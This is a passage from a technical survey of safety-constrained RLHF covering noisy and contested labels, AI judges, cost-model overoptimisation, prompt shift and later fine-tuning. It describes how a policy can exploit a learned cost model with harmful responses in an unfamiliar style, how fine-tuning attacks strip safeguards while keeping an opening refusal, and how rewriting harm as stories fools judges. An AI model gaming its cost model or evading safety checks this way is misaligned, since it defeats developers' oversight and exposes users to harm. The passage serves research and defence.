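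One study deliberately reversed comparisons in two datasets and tested how often each trained model preferred the correct response. With 40% of comparisons reversed in HH_Golden, an Anthropic dataset, the study's method was right 98.8% of the time and the best alternative 62.0%. But a model of the same simple form as the method had chosen which pairs to reverse, so the errors followed a pattern that the method could learn. Without added errors, the method was right 99.6% of the time and the best alternative 99.2%.

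None of these experiments trained a policy under a cost limit, so only the derivation supports using the corrections for that purpose. Reversing comparisons automatically is also risky, because a label that is unlikely under the model may be either a mistake or the sincere view of someone whose opinion is rare in the data.

### When careful readers disagree

Most safety datasets have too few labels per response to show how raters' opinions differ. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

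The smaller set excludes 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This targets carelessness more directly than the answer key Dai and colleagues used to select annotators, which also screens out careful people who disagree with the key.

The raters disagreed a great deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.24 among all 123 raters, including the 19 whose ratings Aroyo and colleagues removed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts who write safety guidelines also labelled the conversations. In 30% of cases the expert said unsafe and the majority of raters said safe, and in 4% the reverse. If the experts are right, the majority's errors run mostly in one direction, and errors of that kind move a learned boundary furthest.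 But the experts' verdicts depend on guidelines that the public never agreed to.

Annotators' backgrounds explain some of the disagreement. *GRASP* (2023) reanalysed the 350 conversations and found systematic differences between demographic groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographics only weakly predicted a person's ratings on the same data. Both findings can be true, because two groups can differ on average while people within each group differ much more. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but are expensive to collect.

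*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gives a sense of the size of these effects in ratings of generated images. It repeatedly drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else, as a typical evaluation might. For each type of violation, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images than panels of men, and they also flagged most of the images the men did. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters flagged, for bias, 24 to 28 images that other panels passed.

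The wording of the question can affect harm scores more than the raters' ethnic group does. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), average scores for harm to others ranged from 1.04 among White raters to 1.24 among South Asian raters. When the same people scored harm to themselves, the averages were about 0.3 to 0.4 lower in every group.

### Turning a split vote into a cost

A constraint needs one cost per response, so somebody has to combine the labelers' votes. Suppose ten people label the three responses in the locked-car example. All ten call A safe and C unsafe. Three call B unsafe because they think a chatbot shouldn't help strangers get into locked cars at all. Three of the ten have had a car stolen, and two of those three call B unsafe.

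Let the cost of a response be the share of people who call it unsafe, or either 0 or 1 if the rule produces a single verdict. The limit on the average cost is 0.1, and $\beta = 1$ as before.

| Rule | Cost of B | A: refuses | B: lawful help | C: fit for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 11% | 79% | 10% |
| Average of the votes | 0.3 | 67% | 33% | 0.2% |
| Most cautious rater | 1 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
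| A separate limit for each group | 0.14 and 0.67 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

The same votes can lead to a model that usually helps or one that nearly always refuses. The example exaggerates this difference because B is the only safe answer that helps. With more answers to choose from, a policy could move to one that nobody objects to.

Majority vote is the best of these rules for removing mistakes. If three people each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But majority vote gives B a cost of zero, the same as a response that everyone accepts.

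The average preserves the split and treats a response that 30% of people reject as three-tenths of a violation, which makes sense if the limit is meant to control how often a random person would object. Training a cost model on the individual votes also preserves the split, but it affects the constraint differently. B's cost becomes the log-odds of 0.3, or −0.85, so B counts as safe and can even offset the cost of C. Under that loss, a minority's objections can raise a response's cost but not above zero, so they can't make the response count as unsafe.

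Here, going by the most cautious rater produces far more instructions for theft than going by the average does. B and C now have the same cost, and C has the higher reward, so the policy uses most of its allowance on C. The rule also depends on the number of raters. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe response, at least one of three raters will flag it 14% of the time, and at least one of ten will flag it 40% of the time. With a panel as large as the one for DICES, almost no response would be labeled safe.

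Setting a separate limit for each group protects people who have had a car stolen when the majority doesn't share their concern. But the strictest group then effectively sets the policy for everyone. The method needs enough labels from every group, and BeaverTails has only 3.34 annotators per response. Someone must also choose the groups, and the weak link between demographics and ratings suggests that the obvious groupings will miss much of the disagreement.

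Which of these rules is best depends on why people disagree. Majority vote is reasonable when most of the disagreement comes from mistakes, but keeping the distribution of votes is better when most of it comes from differences in values. A developer can find out which by asking the same people again after a few weeks or having them explain their verdicts. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere beliefs from error still needs work.

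### Labels from AI models

A language model can label responses far more cheaply than a person can, and its labels can match people's well. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI judges, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, with three people on 80 examples. The AI judges agreed with people on whether the final response was unsafe at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across the study's measures, they agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on some safety questions.

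Other results are much less encouraging. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset with automatic labels, and kept the original label for 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%).

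In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three AI judges gave the same label to only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. If each judge had picked yes or no by coin flip, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. The result shows that the choice of judge and instructions can greatly affect the labels. Two of the judges were small models, and the responses came from 15 tests with different instructions, some of them unrelated to safety, so the result doesn't mean that AI labels are generally no better than chance.

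Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI judges better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges may also make one kind of error more often than the other. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether AI judges recognise human rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, by about twenty to one in Fanar's case, while ChatGPT did not. A cost model trained on labels that miss violations will place its boundary too high, as in the derivation above.

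Using several AI judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, even when they were different kinds of model. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of responses, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8% when their errors are independent, but leaves it at 10% when they are all wrong about the same responses.

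Consistent labeling errors are also worse for training than random ones. When people mislabel financial advice at random, their mistakes partly cancel out across many examples. But if an AI judge always labels a certain kind of bad advice as safe, the cost model learns to do the same, and training won't penalize the policy for giving that advice. Evaluating the policy with the same judge would then miss the problem.

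A single pair of error rates can't correct for this, because the rates differ between kinds of harm. It would be better to have people check a random sample in each category, estimate $m$ and $f$ there, and focus the remaining human effort on the categories where the AI labels are worst. To identify contested responses, several people would also need to check each sampled response, since one AI label doesn't show whether people disagree.

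## When prompts and responses change

Even with perfect labels, a cost model is reliable only on prompts and responses like the ones people labelled. Training moves the policy towards responses that nobody labelled. After release, users send prompts that were rare or absent in training, and later fine-tuning can change the policy itself. In each case, the policy can exceed its cost limit in use even though the developer's records show it within the limit.

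### Responses the cost model never saw

Suppose the locked-car model can also give a response E, which contains instructions a thief could use, written in an unusual style that no annotator saw. People would assign E a cost of 2, the same as C, but the cost model assigns it −1. Its reward is 3. The reference model gives E 1% of the time and A, B and C 33% of the time each. The table shows the best policy under an average-cost limit of zero.

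| KL coefficient | A: refuses | B: lawful help | C: fit for theft | E: fit for theft, unusual style | Learned average cost | Share people would call unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 10% | 49% | 37% | 4% | 0 | 41% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0% | 0.1% | 33% | 67% | 0 | 99.9% |

With a strong KL penalty, E does little harm. With the weaker penalty that Dai and colleagues used in Safe RLHF, E nearly replaces lawful help, because E has a higher reward and the cost model gives both the same cost. E also offsets the cost of C. The policy meets the limit exactly even though almost every response is unsafe.

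The mechanism behind this extreme example is common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that optimisation can move a policy to outputs that were rare or absent in the data behind its scores. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this shift affects a reward model's accuracy. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during training and checked whether each contained a token that the reward model's training data would not support at that point. They used a larger model in place of human judges to decide which of two responses was better. The reward model agreed with it 75.91% of the time on responses without such tokens, but only 58.10% of the time on responses with them, which is not far above chance. The share of responses with such tokens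 grew as training went on.

The test used a reward model, not a cost model. But the two are the same kind of network, trained with nearly the same loss function, so there is little reason to expect a cost model to hold up better when prompts and responses change.

### How far one can trust a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller models kept rising.

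With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and returning the one with the highest learned score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For instance, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ gives the largest improvement at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples. At $d = 5$, there is no improvement left. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

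Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline in the true score. Larger policies didn't overoptimise more. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to where it started, but didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy. This last result may depend on the experimental settings, according to the paper.

Part of the effect comes from selecting on noise, which also applies to costs. Suppose true costs average 1, and the cost model adds independent noise with the same variance, with both normally distributed. Responses with a learned cost of 0 then have an average true cost of 0.5, so selecting them meets a limit of zero on the learned cost but exceeds it on the average true cost. If this were the only problem, lowering the learned cost further would still lower the true cost, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw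 true scores get worse, so independent, normally distributed noise can't be the whole explanation.

A constraint gives some protection that plain maximisation doesn't, because once the learned average cost is below the threshold, the multiplier falls and training stops pushing the cost down. But training still pushes the reward up, and the easiest way to do that within the limit may be to find responses like E.

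### Using constraints to stop in time

If a learned score is useful only up to a point, that point can serve as a limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using two scores for dialogue, one for resemblance to a reference reply and one for having the same intent. They used the term *proxy point* for the value beyond which increasing a score lowers true quality. Because the two scores were correlated, their proxy points together differed from those for each score alone.

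Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each score at its proxy point. The multipliers can become negative, so they can push a score back down if it overshoots. This method had the best evaluation score at the end of training and stayed more stable than ordinary PPO when both trained for three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

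Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 on one dialogue dataset, using other automatic measures of text as the "true" quality. They acknowledge as a weakness that the method needs the true measure to find the proxy points. For harm, people would have to label the policy's responses during training, and training would stop when they judged the responses more harmful but the learned cost had not risen. In the locked-car example, this check would catch E once it was common enough to appear in the sample.

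### Being cautious about unfamiliar responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues instead keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, whereas the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model regardless of the reward model's reliability. They train one network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They then assign the lowest possible value to tokens the data don't support and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives.

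The equivalent for safety would give unsupported tokens the highest possible cost. E would then have a high cost from the start, but so would a new and safe way of helping. That may be acceptable for a cost model, where missing harm is the more serious error.

Other methods estimate how uncertain a score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain rewards in GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. It reports less exploitation of the reward model on three datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF. A simpler method is to train several cost models and use the highest cost any of them predicts. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same labels may all underestimate the cost of E.

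*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* offers a general form, in which the policy is trained for the worst objective in a set. The paper shows that ordinary constrained training is the special case where the objectives differ only in the multiplier on cost. Training that way protects against a different weight on cost, but not against a cost model that is wrong about E. To cover that error, the set would have to include other plausible cost models.

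### When a safety filter feeds a reward model

Overoptimisation can also happen without training. A system can generate $N$ candidate responses, discard those that a safety model rejects and return the one with the highest reward, much like the selection step in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analysed how this fails. A few unsafe responses pass the filter, and selecting for high reward then favours them.

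Suppose a candidate has probability $p$ of being unsafe, passing the filter and scoring above every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response with probability at least

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this probability is 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter's average error is a poor guide to this risk, because an arbitrarily accurate filter still fails if $N$ is large enough and the few responses it wrongly accepts have the highest rewards. Their language-model experiments support this explanation. Unsafe output increased with $N$ because an accepted unsafe response became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

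The remedy they study limits how strongly selection can favour any response. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter. Let $K$ be the average, over the responses the system returns, of how many times more likely selection has made them. The unsafe share of the output is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

however many candidates there are. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $K = 2$, the bound is about 11%. This limits how much selection can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove them, and Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto note that the cautious method isn't safer than plain selection for every reward model.

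### New labels in every round

The most direct remedy is to label the current policy's responses. Safe RLHF did this in each of its three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of each round's cost model on test data from that round, and the accuracy of a model trained and tested on a balanced mix of all three rounds.

| Cost model | Safety labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
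| Round 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| Round 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |
| All rounds | 85.83% | 70.44% |

The drop of about ten points after the first round may be due to harder test data rather than worse cost models. By the second round, the policy was giving fewer blatantly harmful answers, and Dai and colleagues had added prompts designed to expose its weaknesses. Both changes would leave more cases near the boundary between safe and harmful, where people also disagree most. Accuracy on comparisons hardly changed, which also suggests that the labels got harder to predict and the cost models didn't get worse. If the model for all rounds did as well on first-round data as the first-round model, it was right on only about 81% of the rest. Testing every cost model on every round's data would show whether the models or the data caused the drop.

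Either way, the later figures are the relevant ones for a developer. A cost model that is right 95% of the time on the starting model's responses may be right only 85% of the time on responses from the model about to be released.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated relabelling under controlled conditions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of annotators, and the policy had 410 million parameters. Each of the four rounds used new labels for 1,000 instructions. After one round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distances, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

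The two choices that mattered most were which labels to train each new reward model on and where to start the policy each round. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust option. A policy that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once it had overoptimised.

Safe RLHF continued from the previous round's model and improved each time, although this was the riskier choice in this study's small experiment. The experiment doesn't show that Safe RLHF should have restarted, because Safe RLHF used a KL coefficient 1,000 times as high, much larger models and human labels. It does suggest keeping the old labels, since a cost model trained only on the newest responses may stop detecting kinds of harm that the policy no longer produces but could return to.

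### When users send different prompts

The limit on average cost holds for the developer's mix of prompts, and the multiplier stops adjusting when training ends. A finished model might, for example, give unsafe responses to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of attacks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training.

| Share of attacks | Unsafe responses to ordinary prompts | Unsafe responses to attacks | Total violation rate |
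|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 2.00% | 2.1% |

The violation rate rises sevenfold although the model hasn't changed. The rate was comfortably below a limit of 0.5% in testing, and it is now four times that limit.

One can bound the change if the old and new mixes of prompts are similar enough. Let $c(x)$ be the policy's average cost on prompt $x$, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the two mixes. The total variation distance between them is

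$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |D'(x) - D(x)|,$$

the share of traffic that would have to move to turn one mix into the other. At worst, all of it moves from the prompt with the lowest cost to the one with the highest, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D'}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[c(x)]\big| \le (c_{\max} - c_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

In the example, 9% of the traffic moved, so the distance is 0.09. If we know only that violation rates lie between 0 and 100%, the overall rate can rise by at most 9 percentage points. If we also know that no type of prompt has a rate above 20% or below 0.1%, the bound is 1.8 points, which equals the increase in the table.

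The bound also shows how much change a safety margin allows for. If average costs per prompt range from −15 to 15, a threshold of −3 keeps the overall average cost at or below zero for any distance up to 0.1.

The bound gives no useful limit for prompts unlike any in the old mix. If a model trained and tested in English moves to users who write only in Swahili, the distance is 1, and the violation rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The bound is also uninformative if the cost has no maximum. Even in ordinary traffic, people rarely send exactly the same text twice, so the prompts from two different months can have almost no strings in common. Getting a useful bound requires grouping prompts into types and assuming that the model behaves the same within each type as before. Attackers look for wordings that break this assumption. Statistical guarantees have the same weakness, and *Reinforcement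 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as in training.

Some changes make the cost model's job different, not just harder:

- In a long conversation, whether a reply is harmful can depend on earlier turns, which a cost model trained on single turns never learned to read together.
- When a model acts as an agent, it runs commands or sends messages. The text of a command to delete files looks the same whether the files are rubbish or the only copy of someone's records.
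- In a new language, the model may understand a harmful request perfectly well from its original training, while the safety labels taught it to refuse only the English version.

### Training for the worst mix

A developer can prepare for changes in the data mix by training for the worst mix within some distance $\rho$ of the original. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this for reward. For each batch of prompts, their algorithm finds the weights, within the allowed distance of equal ones, under which the current policy performs worst, then updates the policy using those weights. They apply the same idea to training the reward model and to DPO. With models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, this improved average results on datasets that weren't used in training, most clearly on reasoning.

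For a safety constraint, the requirement would become

$$\max_{D':\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D') \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D',\, y \sim \pi}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

In the traffic example with $\rho = 0.09$, the worst mix has 10% attacks. Under a limit of 0.5%, the model would fail during training, when the developer can still change it.

The algorithm can only reweight prompts it already has, so if the dataset contains no attacks, reweighting won't show how the model responds to them. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) reweights parts of responses in a similar way and found more consistent results when mathematics problems were reworded. Neither that paper nor Mandal and colleagues tested a safety limit.

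Reported violation rates for safety-tuned models can be much higher on new kinds of prompts, but the tests are hard to compare. Beaver-v3's violation rate was about 2% on its developers' own test prompts, whereas a similarly trained model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reached 43% on JailbreakBench attacks. The models and the human judges also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Most versions of RAD kept an advantage over Safe RLHF on unseen HarmBench prompts, so the ranking of methods may change less than the violation rates when the prompts change.

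### Constraints written in words

A rule such as "do not reveal private data" covers cases missing from the labelled examples, so learning such rules might give a constraint that still works when the setting changes. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes inferring these rules from good and bad demonstrations and training the policy against the worst settings.

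Their experiment is much smaller than the proposal. An agent must cross a five-by-five grid while avoiding a dangerous square, with its position given to it as a sentence. Partway through training, a second square becomes dangerous.

| Agent | Constraint | Violations per episode before | Violations per episode after | Episodes that safely reach the goal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table | None | 1.76 | 2.59 | 19% |
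| Simple table | Learned | 0.83 | 1.52 | 23% |
| Simple table | Written by hand | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% |
| DistilBERT | None | 1.34 | 2.18 | 29% |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| DistilBERT | Written by hand | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% |

The learned constraint reduced violations, but they still nearly doubled after the change. DistilBERT, a small language model, committed no violations, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time, and a model can avoid danger by staying still. The test also doesn't show that a constraint carries over to a new setting, because Chua and colleagues kept training with new demonstrations that marked the second square as dangerous. In the simple version, the learned constraint was a table of probabilities rather than a sentence. The experiment gives the idea little support, though it remains attractive.

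### When later fine-tuning wears the constraint away

Developers often fine-tune a finished model again, for example on customer-service conversations. The new objective usually has no cost term, so it doesn't keep the cost within the limit.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Harmless data also weakened safeguards, though less. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Alpaca demonstrations raised the harmful share of its responses to the study's test prompts from under 1% to about 16%.

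A follow-up by Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), offers an explanation. They found that safety-trained models differed from the same models before safety training mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Making a model without safety training begin its response with a refusal also made it much safer.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and gives harmful help in 80% of the remaining cases. Its violation rate on harmful requests is then 1.6%. If fine-tuning on helpful answers lowers the share of refusals to 90%, the violation rate rises to 8%, even if the model's behavior after each kind of opening stays the same.

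Their defence limits how far those tokens can move. For each token $y_t$ in the new data, the loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the model before this fine-tuning. At first, every token gets the same push as in ordinary training. Once a token has become three times as likely, the push falls to 20% of its original strength if $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 95% if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi, Panda and colleagues used larger values for the first five tokens than for the rest. This preserved much more safety than ordinary fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new tasks.

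Defences that protect only the opening of a response leave the rest vulnerable. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a fine-tuning attack that got past these defences by keeping the opening refusal and changing what follows. Safety training that extends further into the response is a better defence. For example, the dual-objective method of Zhao and colleagues teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

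None of these defences measures cost. A developer could keep the cost model and the multiplier during later fine-tuning, but this would help only if the new data included risky prompts. If the data contain only bread recipes, the average cost stays low and the multiplier stays at zero, however badly the model's answers about locked cars deteriorate. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose a defence that works through the training objective, but not on people who download the weights and train the model themselves.

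## Measuring whether the constraint holds

Wrong labels, new prompts and later fine-tuning can all cause a model to exceed its limit, so a developer has to test the finished model. A test might support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The learned average cost is under the threshold | Cost-model scores for new responses to held-out prompts | Safe responses may offset unsafe ones, and the cost model may be wrong |
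| A judge model finds few unsafe responses | Verdicts on many independent prompts, from a judge that had no part in training | The judge may miss harm, and real prompts may differ from test prompts |
| People would find few unsafe responses in real use | Human verdicts on a random sample of real conversations | People may disagree, and users may change what they ask |

In the locked-car example, the policy that gives instructions usable for theft 37% of the time meets a threshold of zero, but any judge that recognises such instructions would flag more than a third of its answers. Counting unsafe responses with the cost model doesn't establish that a policy is safe either. RePO's version of Alpaca-7B was 96% safe according to its cost model but 72% safe according to GPT-4o, though the two judged responses to different prompts.

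A low rate of harmful responses in a test doesn't guarantee a low rate in real use, even when people judge the responses. People found only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, but the test prompts covered the same kinds of harm as the training prompts. The rate in real use could be lower, because most users ask about ordinary things, or higher, if attackers find weaknesses that the test didn't reveal.

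### How many prompts a low rate requires

If a model's true violation rate is $r$, it gets through $n$ independent prompts without a failure with probability $(1-r)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a developer needs a clean test long enough to make this probability 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A test of 1,000 prompts is too short, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score.

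The table gives the highest violation rate that is consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections used between 80 and 520 prompts. That is enough to distinguish a 40% violation rate from a 10% one, but not enough to support claims about rare failures.

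The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose a test of 3,000 prompts consists of 300 harmful requests, each in ten wordings. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test is only as informative as one with 300 prompts, and finding no violations supports an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate instead of 0.1%.

The rate of unsafe responses also understates the risk from a persistent user. If an attack works 5% of the time, a user who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To measure this risk, a developer has to sample many responses to each prompt and count the prompts with at least one unsafe response.

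### Correcting for the judge's errors

Reading thousands of responses is expensive, so most researchers use a judge model, which makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is the earlier formula for labelling errors, solved for the true rate. If a judge flags a share $q$ of all responses, misses a share $m$ of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, the true violation rate is

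$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 2.45% of a model's responses and misses 15% of the unsafe ones.

| Safe responses wrongly flagged | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 3% | −0.7% |

The negative estimate shows that a false-alarm rate of 3% doesn't fit the data. False alarms matter so much here because nearly all the responses are safe, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can account for most of the flags.

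The same errors distort comparisons between models. A judge that misses 15% of unsafe responses and flags 2% of safe ones overstates violation rates below 12% and understates those above it. If training lowered the true rate from 53% to 0.54%, the judge would report a fall from 46% to 2.45%, making a nearly hundredfold reduction look nineteenfold.

To estimate $m$ and $f$, people have to label some of the responses the judge has labelled. These estimates are uncertain too, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the test has 3,000 responses, and people label another 200 unsafe and 200 safe ones and find that the judge mislabelled 15% and 2% of them, respectively. The interval for the true violation rate then runs from 0 to 2.6%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. With 5,000 labelled safe responses instead of 200, the interval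 would run from 0 to 1.4%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

Having people check the judge's verdicts directly is often easier. Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of a million responses. People read 500 of the flagged responses, chosen at random, and find that 20% are unsafe. They also read 3,000 of the others and find no unsafe ones. The violation rate is then at least about 0.1% and probably no more than about 0.2%. This takes 3,500 human verdicts and doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates in advance.

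A judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. A safer model's remaining violations are probably subtler, so the judge may miss more of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns researchers not to share one calibration across models without justifying it. Its checklist also includes stating whether a reported rate is raw or corrected, how many calibration labels were used, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

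### How reliable safety judges are

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses from JailbreakBench. Half of the responses were unsafe by majority vote of three people.

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
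| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |

WildGuard missed only one of the 50 unsafe responses, but with so few examples its true miss rate could be as high as 9%. Its 12% false alarm rate is a bigger problem for measuring rare violations. If that rate held on another test, WildGuard would flag 12% of the responses from a perfectly safe model.

The last column comes from a test in which a language model rewrote the responses as stories without changing their substance. People gave the rewritten responses the same labels as before, but three of the four judges missed more harm. This matters for constrained training because fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its content, so a policy could appear safer only because the judge misses more harm in the new style.

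Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, gave eight judges the same 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. All eight agreed on only 55.5% of the replies. One judge was a simple keyword filter, which explains some of the disagreement. The two judges that agreed most gave the same verdict 94.2% of the time. Adding a sentence or two of framing around an unchanged reply changed many verdicts for some judges and hardly any for others. For GPT-4o-mini, a stricter instruction to grade only the harmful content removed most of the effect, so a judge's prompt can matter as much as the model behind it.

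Judges also differ in which way they err, so a developer can't assume the direction of the error. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people checked 200 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had missed harm. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a safety method for models that process audio, found the opposite in a check of 500 responses. Its judge missed harm in 3 responses and wrongly flagged 43 as harmful, mostly because the topic sounded dangerous. Both papers conclude that their judge's bias makes their method look worse than it is, which may be true in each case.

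The 93% figure also needs care because the judge missed some unsafe responses. People checked 100 responses that the judge called unsafe and 100 that it called safe, and 13 of the latter were unsafe. If a model had 2.45% of its responses flagged and 13% of the rest were also unsafe, about 15% of all its responses would be unsafe. The share of missed responses is probably much lower for a model that rarely does harm, but people would have to check that model's unflagged responses to confirm this.

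High agreement can also be misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested whether judges change their verdicts on translated responses. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict in different languages almost 99% of the time. After correction for chance, its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it called almost everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses of the same kind unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. That is a different standard of safety, and correcting for judge error can't show which standard to use.

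AI judges can do much better than this. In *Chain of Risk*, they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But that study used 80 examples, too few to support claims about violation rates of 1% or less.

### A release test with a statistical guarantee

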